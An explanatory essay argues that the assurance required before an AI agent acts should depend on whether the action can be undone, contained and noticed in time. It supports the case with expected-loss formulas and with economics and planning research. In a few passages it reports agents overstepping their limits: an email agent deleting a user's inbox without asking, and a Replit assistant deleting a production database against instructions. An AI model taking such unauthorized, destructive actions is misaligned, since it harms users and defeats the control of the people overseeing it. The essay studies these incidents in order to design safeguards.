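# Reversibility and containment as the test for tolerating unpredictable AI behavior

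## Unpredictable AI systems and the problem of assuring them

Reversibility and containment are properties of an action that bear on how much freedom an AI system should have to take it. An action is reversible to the degree that someone can undo its effects. It is contained if there is a limit on how far its effects can spread, whatever the action turns out to be. Both properties matter most for AI systems that are valuable because they do things their makers did not foresee. Engineers usually show that a machine is safe by showing what it will do, but they cannot do this for long, if at all, with such systems. One proposal is to worry less about how predictable an action is and more about whether people could undo it, limit its effects and notice in time if it went wrong.

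### Systems that keep producing something new

An open-ended system keeps producing new behaviors, designs or problems instead of converging on one solution to a fixed goal. Biological evolution is the usual model. A well-known example from machine learning is POET, a 2019 program that trains a population of simulated agents, each on its own obstacle course. The program keeps altering the courses slightly to find ones on which the agents' performance diverges, and it occasionally moves an agent to a different course. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that agents trained this way eventually solve courses that agents trained directly on those courses cannot. No one designed the courses or planned the sequence of training that led the agents to solve them.

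Hughes and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, also define open-endedness formally. A system is open-ended for an observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the products up to number t. Novelty means that for every t and every T > t there is some later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T), so an observer who stops learning will eventually meet something harder to predict. Learnability means that L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T, so an observer who keeps watching predicts better. A television showing static is not open-ended, because the viewer soon knows all there is to know about the noise. In practice, novelty may also run out. AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated world, stops surprising its observers after about a month of training.

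Today's research agents are a less pure but more practical case. An AI agent is a system that can act through tools, for example by running code, changing records or sending messages, and each use of a tool is a tool call. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI that runs its own research. A person provides a research brief, one agent turns it into an experimental design, and another writes the starting program and the program that will score every attempt. Several workers then run in parallel. In each cycle, an ideation agent, which may read earlier results but may not run or change anything, writes a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a list of checks. An execution agent takes these into a separate workspace, edits the code, runs it and measures the result. A new program replaces the worker's best one only if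 it is correct and scores higher. Further agents test which components mattered, draft a paper and check its numbers against the data.

Working autonomously, the system came up with an optimization method that matched or beat CMA-ES, an established algorithm, on five of seven control tasks that were new to it. The system is less open-ended than POET in one respect, because its scoring program stays fixed while the hypotheses change. Lange and colleagues complain that fully autonomous research agents explore too narrowly and tend to refine whatever already scores well. Still, the people who write the brief do not know what method the agent will produce, and they would have little use for it if they did.

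### What assurance asks for

Assurance is evidence and argument, given before or during use, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose. Its most developed form is the safety case, a structured argument that Britain formally introduced for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers build one. They begin with a broad claim, such as that an aircraft's control system is acceptably safe. They split it into smaller claims about components and operating conditions, and support each with evidence such as test results, design checks or formal proofs. They also list hazards in advance, for instance by working backward from a possible accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

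Assuring a system depends on predictability, which is how well someone can say in advance what the system will do in a given situation. Classical safety cases assume that the same inputs produce the same outputs and that engineers understand how the parts behave. Predictability also has practical value because operators can guard against failures they expect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, surveyed aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and concluded that it is better for a system to have failures people can anticipate, even if a less predictable system would fail less often.

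Assurance has never relied on prediction alone. Lee and colleagues count physical containment and procedural barriers among its classical tools, and Rabanser and colleagues measure the severity of failures separately. They keep severity out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. One of their measures scores an agent higher for taking similar steps each time it repeats a task, but they acknowledge that people doing open-ended creative work may not want this. Such users want some of the variation that assurance normally counts as a defect.

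AI systems strain the classical method even without open-endedness. Developers train a model and then find out what it can do, rather than writing its behavior line by line. An outside supplier may also update the model in a product after the product's safety case is complete. Developers have been slow to adjust. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers' safety frameworks and found that the weakest area of risk treatment was assurance processes, which here means measures against losing control of a model. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, and the others scored between 0% and 22%.

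### Creativity against control

The problem is more fundamental for open-ended systems. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gave an early account of why, distinguishing what the experimenter wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the reward closely matches what the experimenter wants. Someone who wants an accurate classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is a guess about which conditions will produce something good, and the resulting agents may pursue something other than what was rewarded. Evolution, for example, selected for survival and reproduction, but it produced humans, who invented birth control.

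The designer's role is therefore "akin to the regulator of an economy", setting incentives and conditions for a process whose results appear much later. Tierra, a 1991 digital world of self-copying programs, shows how far those results can be from the starting point. It began with one program written by the experimenter, from which parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites.

Ecoffet and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether anyone can steer such a process. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did serious ecological damage and failed to control it. The paper offers "few confident recommendations" and proposes research instead. One experiment would pause an open-ended run, copy it, restart the copies with different random seeds and measure how far they diverge. Another would test whether a search can find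 the designs people want without ever trying out a catastrophic one. The near-term danger the researchers had in mind was mostly that agents trained in simulation would fail in the real world. An agent that already has access to a mailbox or a database can do damage without first being moved out of a simulation.

Hughes and colleagues argue that doing without open-ended systems would mean doing without superhuman AI. A superhuman AI must by definition perform a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, and for that, they hold, it has to create and test knowledge of its own. They think it unlikely that anyone could efficiently collect a training set in advance that would teach this skill, because discovery depends on reacting to what one has already found. One can doubt this forecast about how AI will develop and still accept the case for judging actions by their reversibility. That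 case requires only that some systems worth having are hard to predict, and The Agentic Scientist already fits that description.

Hughes and colleagues advise pursuing safety and open-endedness together from the start. People must be able to understand and direct what the system makes, and the system should alert them to unexpected and possibly important results. Hughes and colleagues regard these as minimum specifications, partly because a system whose products humans can no longer learn from is no longer open-ended for them. They also want decision-makers to be ready to change the rules quickly and after the fact, and so concede that some of the products will arrive before anyone has judged them.

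Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt the same definition in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, first posted in 2025, but draw a more worried conclusion. An evaluator who certifies a system and then stops monitoring it is an observer who has stopped learning. On their account, an artifact passes if its expected harm, given what the evaluator knows at the time, stays below a threshold. The certificate fails when a later artifact's expected harm exceeds that threshold. They conclude that open-ended AI is inherently unpredictable and that nobody can establish its safety once and for all at deployment.

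The definition alone does not show that the certificate will fail. A system that meets it will produce surprises, but not necessarily harmful ones, and POET's stranger obstacle courses never hurt anybody. For the certificate to fail, the system's products must also be able to do damage. One of Sheth and colleagues' cases suggests the same thing. An agent built on the OpenClaw software was working through a user's email when its working memory filled up. It lost an earlier instruction to ask before acting and began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely. The moment of failure was hard to foresee, but deleting email is an ordinary action, and the harm came from the deletion rather than from any novelty in what the agent did.

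Sheth and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation in place of a single test, human and automated oversight during operation, limits on exploration, and alignment methods that keep adapting as the system changes. They ask policymakers to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems. They also argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. They add that the right balance depends on the application and that art and games can tolerate more exploration than science or robotics. Their central concern is open-ended deployment without constraints where failures could be "severe or irreversible". Sandboxes and limits on real-world actions are among the remedies they list.

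### The proposal

The proposal makes that remedy central. Under it, people should demand more assurance before an AI system takes an action the harder the action's effects would be to undo, the farther they could spread and the longer they could go unnoticed. They should not demand more merely because nobody could have predicted the action.

Some recent documents come close to this proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for human decisions at points calibrated to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. In banking, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) scales scrutiny by an agent's autonomy, the reversibility of its actions and its "blast radius", or how much a failure could reach. Both also consider other factors. The proposal is bolder because it gives unpredictability no weight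 of its own.

Its three conditions are separate, and an action can meet one while failing another.

- **Reversible.** Someone can restore the effects of the action, and not only its visible record, to what they were.
- **Contained.** Limits cap how far the effects can spread, and the limits hold whatever the action is.
- **Observable.** Someone able to respond notices the effects reliably, and does so within the recovery window, the time during which undoing is still possible.

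*Infinity Machine* (2026) reports three research runs that an agent carried out without human intervention. Each run had a spending cap of $30, so the developers knew the most the agent could spend without having to predict what it would try. The cap limited only spending. In the first run, which took 1 hour 42 minutes and cost $9.86, the agent searched for large sets of code words. An audit step checked the best results already on record for the problem and found a public code of 223 words, which stopped the agent from reporting a false discovery. If the false claim had reached readers, the spending cap could not have undone that.

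Severity, or how bad an effect is, differs from all three. Permanently losing a scratch file is trivial, while a wrong setting that halts a payment service for an hour is serious even if a single command restores it. The financial-stability paper includes recoverability in its measure of severity, which makes some sense because a harm that is quickly repaired is smaller. But combining the two hides the fact that a reversible effect may stay minor only if somebody notices and acts, while a minor effect stays minor even if everybody ignores it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) records an agent's reversibility separately from its impact on customers and markets, which seems better.

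Authorization, or whether an action was allowed, is also separate from reversibility. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) explain that whether a human must approve an action depends on how people have set up the system, while whether anyone can undo it depends on the action. Their scale accordingly separates changes that are easy to roll back, such as drafts and pending records, from final submissions and payments. A manager's signature does not make a payment easier to recall. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The instructions made the deletion unauthorized, but whether anyone could recover the data depended on backups. *AgentStripes* (2026), a checklist for rating agents, likewise has separate entries for controlling consequential actions and for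 being able to recover from them.

### A research agent with four tools

Suppose a group developing battery electrolytes gives a research agent four tools. The agent can run a simulation in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's effects from reaching other systems. It can also edit the group's shared database of measurements, email an outside collaborator, and start a synthesis in an automated laboratory.

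The agent is invented, but its tools are all plausible. The AI Scientist, the predecessor of Sakana's current system, ran only computational experiments, but *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) names automated chemistry laboratories as a possible extension. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have since connected an AI scientist to an automated laboratory that studies brewer's yeast, as Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots and AI running experiments around the clock in battery chemistry and other fields.

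Suppose the agent has an idea that nobody in the group would have had, about a class of solvents they had all dismissed. If it tests the idea in the simulation and the idea is bad, the group loses some computing time. If it decides that the old measurements must be wrong and changes them in the shared database, the group can restore the earlier values from a backup, but colleagues may already have planned experiments around the new ones. If it emails the collaborator, the group can't take the message back once the collaborator has read it. If it starts the synthesis, the reaction uses up the reagents and may leave a product that nobody expected.

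The idea is equally unforeseen each time, so a standard based on predictability alone would treat the four tool calls alike. Under the proposal, the agent could run the simulation more or less freely, but the other three calls would need more scrutiny first. The name of the tool isn't enough to determine how much more. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) classes both emails to third parties and changes to production databases as irreversible, but changes to a database with a full change history are much easier to undo than a sent email. A few milliliters of a well-understood mixture in a sealed enclosure may need less scrutiny than an email with the group's unpublished results attached.

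## The case for judging consequences instead of predictability

The argument for the proposal has four steps:

1. Nobody can predict some of the behavior that makes these systems useful.
2. An error costs little if someone catches it and undoes it.
3. Checking a result is often easier than checking a plan.
4. So the evidence that people demand before an action should rise as their chance of recovering from it falls.

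Most of these ideas predate AI agents. Political scientists, economists and philosophers developed them in debates about nuclear power, forests and new technology in general, and several of the objections come from the same debates.

### Acting without knowing the outcome

Days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky used his letter *Trial Without Error* (1979) to attack the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against error. Under such a rule, he wrote, "you can't do anything new at all." Proving that no harm will occur requires ruling out every hypothetical harm, and there are far more of these than harms that ever happen. Wildavsky also thought the rule would make people less safe over time, because early versions of a technology are rarely reliable and engineers improve them by finding out what goes wrong.

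He contrasted anticipation, which means foreseeing and preventing harms, with resilience, the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur. He wanted people to balance the two by guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous harms and relying on resilience for the rest. In energy policy, that meant keeping a variety of sources so that the country could cope if any one failed.

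David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. As *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains, Collingridge put more weight on making decisions easy to correct, whereas many later writers have tried to escape the dilemma by forecasting better. He favored options with a low "control cost", his term for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. He also favored technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can discover and remedy a mistake quickly and that the mistake makes little difference to the final payoff. His case studies included high-rise buildings, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. They had long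 lead times, large units and heavy capital costs, all of which made mistakes expensive to correct.

One objection is that unpredictability is a matter of degree and that developers should try to reduce it first. Better testing would help with some systems. People can also often predict part of what matters. For example, the group with the electrolyte agent cannot predict its next idea, but they know which four tools it has.

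Predictability still matters under the proposal, as it does in industries that prefer expected failures, but only because it makes errors rarer, smaller or easier to repair. If a good backup gives a group the same benefit, unpredictable behavior does the group little harm. A harder objection to answer is that someone must also predict whether a new action is reversible, which may be no easier than predicting the action.

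### What a corrected mistake costs

A simple formula makes the second step more exact. Let p be the chance that an action is an error and r the chance that someone notices the error and undoes it in time. Let C be the cost of recovering from it and H the harm if nobody does. The expected loss per action is

p[rC + (1 − r)H].

Suppose an agent makes an error in 5% of its actions. Undoing an error costs $10, and an error that isn't undone costs $10,000. If people catch and undo 99% of the errors, the expected loss is 0.05 × ($9.90 + $100), or about $5.50 per action. If they can't undo any, it is $500 per action. The agent is equally error-prone in both cases, but the expected loss is about 90 times as large in the second.

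Small losses add up, but even with 99% recovery, over nine tenths of the expected loss comes from the errors that nobody undoes. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day at this error rate makes 50 errors a day. Finding and repairing nearly all of them costs about 500 a day. The rest cost about 5,000 a day, although there is only one every two days on average. A group that wants to reduce its losses further should usually work on these unrepaired errors before it tries to make repairs cheaper.

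People may also become careless once they know they can undo things, but they would have to be extremely careless to cancel the benefit. If p rose tenfold to 0.5 because everyone relied on the backups, the expected loss would be about 55, still well below 500. Neglecting the backups themselves is more dangerous, because that lowers r.

The formula also leaves out learning from errors, which Wildavsky considered important. People can learn only from errors they notice, and catching and undoing one may lower p for the next action.

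### Checking results instead of plans

*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to build software for AI agents around these ideas. At the time, people typically checked the code or commands that a language model proposed before letting it run them. Patil and colleagues observed that code is notoriously hard to understand by reading it. They proposed that in many cases people should let the model act and then check the outcome, which they called "post-facto validation". To make this tolerable, they designed a program that runs the model's actions with an undo function and limits on damage.

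How undo worked depended on the kind of action:

- **Requests to online services.** GoEx looked in a table for a call that would reverse the request. If it found none, it had the language model write one, and then recorded whether the reversal had worked. The idea was to let the model be wrong at most once about each new kind of request. Developers who wanted more certainty could fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to actions they knew how to reverse.
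- **Databases.** The user could have the model write a reverse operation, which GoEx first tried out on a miniature database that the model also wrote. Alternatively, GoEx could hold the change open as an unfinished transaction until the user either committed it or rolled it back. The transaction guaranteed that undo would work but slowed the system down and could keep other users waiting.
- **Files.** GoEx could test a reverse operation on a copy of the directory or save earlier versions with Git, a standard version-control program. Git tracks only the directory in which someone has set it up, so GoEx confined the model to that directory.

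For actions that cannot be undone, Patil and colleagues tried to limit the damage instead. In their standard example, a user who cannot take back a sent email can still let the model read mail but not send it. GoEx also looked for the name of a service in the user's request and gave the model credentials for that service alone, so a request to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, would not expose the user's bank account.

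The design is sensible, but some of its guarantees are weak. One mistake in reversing a bank transfer could be very expensive, even though the same mistake with a calendar entry is only a nuisance. A reversal that works on a miniature database may fail on the real one if the miniature leaves out whatever makes the real one complicated. Giving the model access only to Slack doesn't limit what it writes there. Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of undo, but someone may have already read the message. They did not measure how often the model's undo calls succeeded.

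Patil and colleagues acknowledged that checking results has limits. They wrote that it is better to taste a cake than to check its recipe, but that with an audit report it may be better to check the process. A reader of a finished audit report cannot easily tell whether the auditor really examined the accounts. Much of a research agent's output is similarly hard to judge from the result. The electrolyte group can see at once whether a simulation crashed, but a plausible result from a badly chosen model might mislead them for months. Patil and colleagues also noted that feedback on an agent's actions may come late, after other work already depends on them.

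This objection narrows the third step but doesn't defeat the argument. If people cannot tell a bad result from a good one, they will not notice errors, so r is low and the formula gives a high expected loss even for an action that is technically easy to reverse. The group should then check the plan or the process first, as an audit firm would. Checking results afterward suits actions whose results people can judge quickly, and the criterion has to weigh the difficulty of judging results against its other factors.

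### How much evidence to demand

The fourth step is that the standard of evidence should depend on r. If the group can accept an expected loss of about 5.5 per action, an error rate of 0.05 is low enough at r = 0.99. At r = 0, every error causes the full loss of 10,000, so the error rate can be at most about 0.00055.

Testing can support such a claim if the agent completes enough trials without an error. An agent with error rate p completes n independent trials without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most p, the group needs enough error-free trials to bring this probability down to 0.05, which takes roughly 3/p trials. That means about 60 trials for an error rate of 0.05 and about 5,500 for 0.00055.

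| Chance of recovery (r) | Average cost of an error | Highest acceptable error rate (p) | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 110 | 0.05 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 1,009 | 0.0054 | 550 |
| 0.5 | 5,005 | 0.0011 | 2,700 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.00055 | 5,500 |

Most of the benefit comes when r is close to 1. If r falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the group needs about nine times as many trials, so a backup that works nine times out of ten is much less reassuring than it sounds.

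The group also needs evidence about r. By the same rule, about 300 successful recoveries in a row would show that recovery works at least 99% of the time. With the 60 trials of the agent, the total is about 360, far below 5,500. Recoveries are also easier to test, because the group can plant errors in a copy of its database as often as it likes and see whether anyone finds and reverses them.

Evidence about recovery has a further advantage when the system is open-ended. The calculation for p assumes that future actions will resemble those in the trials, but an open-ended system is useful partly because its future actions will not. The group can learn little from 5,500 clean trials about an idea that leads the agent to do something new. A backup procedure can stay the same while the agent's ideas change, so evidence about recovery tends to stay relevant for longer, at least while the agent's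 new actions fall within what the backup covers.

In some cases the group will have no useful estimate of p. It can cautiously set p to 1, which assumes that the action will go wrong. The expected loss is then rC + (1 − r)H, or about 110 at r = 0.99 and 10,000 at r = 0. If the group can't count on recovery either, it has to set r to 0, and the loss is simply H. Containment matters most in this situation, because only a cap on H can reduce the loss. If some limit guarantees that the action can do no more than 100 worth of harm, the loss is at most 100. The $30 spending cap on the research runs in *Infinity Machine* limited financial losses in this way.

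### Waiting, releasing and trying things out

So far the calculation has treated each action separately, but people can often wait, learn something and decide later. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) gave an influential account of what people lose by giving up this option in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a redwood forest that the authorities may preserve or open to clear-cut logging. They can still log a preserved forest later, but they cannot undo the logging. When they do not yet know the costs and benefits of logging, it is worth giving something up to wait for that information. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*, also published in 1974.

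Economists use the term "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. It arises when people are uncertain, at least one choice is irreversible, and they can expect to learn more.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in its simplest form. There are two periods, and the planner learns the truth at the start of the second. Let B₁ be the benefit in the first period, B₂ the benefit in the second, and θ the unknown fact on which B₂ depends. A planner who develops the land at once gets

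V(develop) = B₁(develop) + E[B₂(develop, θ)],

where E stands for the expected value. A planner who waits can choose the better option after learning θ, and so gets

V(wait) = B₁(wait) + E[max{B₂(develop, θ), B₂(preserve, θ)}].

A careless planner replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages and picks the option with the larger average. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, did this. It undervalues waiting because the average benefit from picking the best option in each possible future is always at least as high as the highest average benefit from any single option. The difference between the two is the quasi-option value.

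Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI product. Releasing it earns 4 now. In the next period, it will either earn another 10 with probability 0.6 or lose 20 with probability 0.4. If the company can recall the product as soon as it learns that the outcome is bad, the release is worth 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. If it cannot, the release is worth 4 + 6 − 8 = 2. The ability to recall is therefore worth 8 to a company that is going to release the product anyway.

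The value of waiting depends on how the company would learn the answer. If it would learn the answer even without releasing the product, perhaps from a competitor's experience, it can release only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. That is more than the expected value of an irreversible release, which is also positive. The careless planner would see that a release in the second period loses 2 on average, conclude that waiting is worth 0, and release at once.

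If only a release can reveal the answer, waiting is worth 0, and even an irreversible release is better. Wildavsky worried about this situation, in which people wait for knowledge that only a trial could give them. Fisher likewise notes that, in his own model, postponing a decision has no option value if the decision maker learns nothing in the meantime.

Suppose instead that the company can release the product to a fraction s of its customers, and that this is enough to reveal the answer. Even if it cannot recall the product from them, it can decide about everyone else later. The trial earns 4s now. The company then earns the full 10 in the good case and loses only 20s in the bad case, so the expected value is 4s + 6 − 8s, or 6 − 4s. A trial with a tenth of the customers is therefore worth 5.6, almost as much as waiting for an answer that arrives by itself. Its worst outcome is a net loss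 of 1.6, compared with 16 for a full release.

If the company cannot recall the trial, it should make the trial as small as possible while still getting the answer. If the company can recall it, the value is 4s + 6 and a full release is best. In both cases the company gets most of the benefit of waiting without depending on someone else to find the answer. The example assumes that a small trial reveals what a large release would do, which may be false if, for instance, the harm appears only when many people use the product at once.

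### When learning does not favor caution

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) showed that the prospect of learning more does not always make it wise to keep more options open. Epstein compared people who face the same uncertainty but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision. If the first decision is all or nothing, the intuitive result holds, and expecting more information can only discourage an irreversible choice. It also holds for a planner who can pave any share of a region's farmland to build highways. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land it is best to pave at first.

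It can fail for someone who is deciding how much to save. Money spent now is gone, so spending limits later choices. Better information about investments makes it more attractive to have money left to invest. But it also raises the return they can expect, so they can worry less about the future and spend more today. Which effect is larger depends on the person's relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how strongly someone dislikes risk in proportion to their wealth. In Epstein's model, people save more if this measure is below 1 and less if it is above 1. He found a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machinery before it knows the price of its product.

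Economists still disagree about how much this matters. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a good whose consumption may do damage later, while scientists gradually learn how much. They found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Prudence here measures how much people increase their precautionary saving when the future becomes less certain. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that several conditions in this literature are sufficient for the intuitive result but not necessary. They think the real exceptions are special cases that are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the result holds whenever information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

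Many of an agent's tool calls, such as sending an email, are all or nothing, and for these choices Epstein's own result supports caution. His exceptions apply more to questions of degree, such as how much of a budget an agent should spend before anyone knows how well it works. A group that expects to understand the agent much better next year may reasonably spend more on it this year. This weakens any general rule that more learning means less commitment, but it does not affect the calculation of expected loss for a single irreversible action.

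### Experiments on other people

The formula adds up losses regardless of who bears them, and the company in the example tested its product on its customers. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) addresses this problem in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience using it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, unlike a new bridge of a familiar design. Introducing such a technology is a social experiment even if nobody calls it one, so van de Poel adapted the ethical principles that govern medical experiments on people.

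Several of the resulting 16 conditions closely match the argument from recoverability. Those responsible should monitor the risks, be able and willing to stop, contain harm as far as reasonably possible, and scale up gradually, both to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. They should also avoid locking society into the technology, and make harm reversible or, where that is impossible, compensate for it. Van de Poel drew partly on Collingridge and Wildavsky, and on the philosopher Karl Popper's preference for small social experiments over revolutionary change. Like them, he doubted that anyone could foresee enough to make prediction the main safeguard.

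Van de Poel's other conditions have no counterpart in the formula. The people affected should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve it. Vulnerable people need extra protection, and the risks and benefits should be distributed fairly. Van de Poel did not require individual consent, because it is often impossible to identify everyone a technology may affect, and because requiring it would let one person veto something that benefits many.

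The case for judging actions by recoverability does not fully account for these conditions. If an agent wrongly freezes a stranger's bank account for a day, the bank can restore the account and may record only a small recovery cost. But the stranger, who never agreed to take part, may have missed a rent payment. Including that loss in C makes the estimate more accurate, but it does not settle whether the bank was entitled to impose the risk. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* has since applied van de Poel's framework to AI at work, where people may find it hard to withdraw from their employer's experiment.

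### The costs of holding back

Sunstein accepts much of the case for keeping options open, but he points out that precautions can be irreversible too. Money that a country spends on cutting emissions cannot be recovered if climate change turns out to be milder than expected. Cutting the use of fossil fuels may also increase the use of nuclear power, which has its own permanent risks. He writes, "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility." Elsewhere, Sunstein argues that taking precautions against every risk would rule out every possible step, including doing nothing.

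Sunstein adds that everything is irreversible in a narrow sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon can never spend that afternoon working. A permanent loss also has to be serious to justify much caution, so the loss of wisdom teeth doesn't call for a special principle.

The expected-loss formula accounts for seriousness through H, but it has no term for what people give up by not acting. An irreversible action with an expected loss of 500 is still worth taking if its expected benefit is 800. If the electrolyte group never lets its agent run a synthesis, it may avoid wasting some reagents but miss a better battery. The criterion should therefore determine how much evidence people need before they act, rather than forbid irreversible actions outright.

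Holding back has an advantage in many ordinary cases because it is often easier to reverse than acting. An agent that does not send an email today can usually send it tomorrow. Waiting loses this advantage when there is a deadline. An agent that notices a dangerous pressure rise in a laboratory reactor and waits for approval may allow an explosion that nobody can undo. In such cases people have to estimate the expected loss from waiting just as they would for acting, and sometimes waiting will need the stronger justification.

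Sunstein identifies a second meaning of irreversibility that arithmetic handles less well. When people mourn the extinction of a species, they mean that the loss is large, but also that something unique is gone and no amount of money is equivalent to it. Expressing H as a single number obscures this difference. One can still compare the chances of such a loss under different plans, but it would be odd to treat the loss as a very large repair cost.

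### Rare catastrophes

Averages can also mislead when most of the danger lies in a very rare event. In the earlier example with r = 0.99, the expected loss was 5.5 per action. Now suppose that one unrecovered error in 10,000 causes a loss of a billion instead of 10,000. This would happen on average once in 20 million actions, too rarely for any realistic series of trials to reveal, but it would raise the expected loss tenfold, to about 55. Anyone who estimated H from ordinary accidents would get a figure that was far too low and have no reason to suspect it.

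The risk also grows with repetition. With these numbers, the chance that a given action leads to an unrecovered error is only 0.0005, but the chance of at least one such error over 1,000 actions is about 39%. A business can absorb a loss of 10,000 every few days if the agent earns enough. But if one of the possible losses would destroy the business, there may be no later earnings to offset it.

Even those who favor trial and error make an exception for large-scale harm. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent such harm, although he thinks resilience is usually the better strategy. Sunstein has doubts about precaution, but he thinks it makes sense to spend money on preventing a complete disaster even when the chance of it is small.

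The best reply to the proposal is to limit H directly. If a cap holds the harm from any action to 10,000, the billion-dollar outcome cannot happen and the expected loss returns to 5.5. This works even if the group does not know how likely the catastrophe was, or never thought of it, as long as the cap covers that kind of harm. A spending limit would not stop an agent from publishing a method for making a toxic compound, and nobody could recall the method once others had copied it. If the resulting harm could reach a billion, keeping the expected loss at 5.5 would require an error rate below about 5.5 in a billion. Showing that would take more than 500 million trials without a failure, so the group would need some other reason for confidence or would have to keep the agent from publishing at all.

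## What it takes to reverse an action

The expected-loss formula depends heavily on r, the chance that someone notices an error and undoes it in time. To estimate r, people have to agree on what counts as undoing an error. Researchers in planning, machine learning and databases have defined this differently, so even something as ordinary as a refund counts under some definitions but not others.

### Getting back to the earlier state

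In automated planning, a branch of AI, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one state of the world to another. A state is a complete list of the facts in the program's model, such as whether a door is open. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) count an action as reversible if some sequence of actions can restore the state that preceded it. Reversibility matters in planning because an irreversible action may lead to a dead end, a state from which no plan reaches the goal.

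Write a[s] for the state that results when someone takes action a in state s, and π[s] for the result of a sequence of actions π. The action is reversible over a set of states S if, for every state s in S in which the action is possible, there is a sequence π such that

π[a[s]] = s.

It is uniformly reversible if the same sequence works for every state in S, and universally reversible if S includes every possible state.

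Suppose the electrolyte agent overwrites a measurement with 4.2. If the old value was 3.9, someone can reverse the change by entering 3.9, and if it was 4.0, by entering 4.0. The action is therefore reversible from either state. But it is not uniformly reversible, because the database is identical afterward in both cases. No single sequence of steps can restore both old values, so someone has to know which one to enter. If the group has a backup, restoring it works whatever the old value was, as long as the backup is up to date. A group cleaning up after an agent usually needs uniform reversibility, since it may not know what was there before.

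Real actions also have uncertain outcomes. Med, Chrpa and colleagues, in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (2024), call an action weakly reversible if each outcome has a way back that works when everything goes well, and strongly reversible if some strategy is guaranteed to lead back eventually. In their example, someone airs a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the window may break it, and nobody can repair it, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. It becomes strongly reversible if the window can break only in a draft and the door was shut to begin with, because the person can close the door before closing the window. The door may fail to shut on the first try, but the guarantee still holds because Med and colleagues assume that someone who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

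An action that can eventually be reversed may still have a high reversal cost. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) therefore ask whether an action can be reversed within a budget k. They describe a shopping agent for which every step costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. If the agent puts an item in the cart, it can undo that for 1. If it places an order, getting back to a full cart costs at least 3 before the item ships, because the agent must cancel, search again and add the item again. After the item ships, it costs at least 12. Neither cost has an upper limit, because the product may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking any action whose worst-case reversal cost has no acceptable limit.

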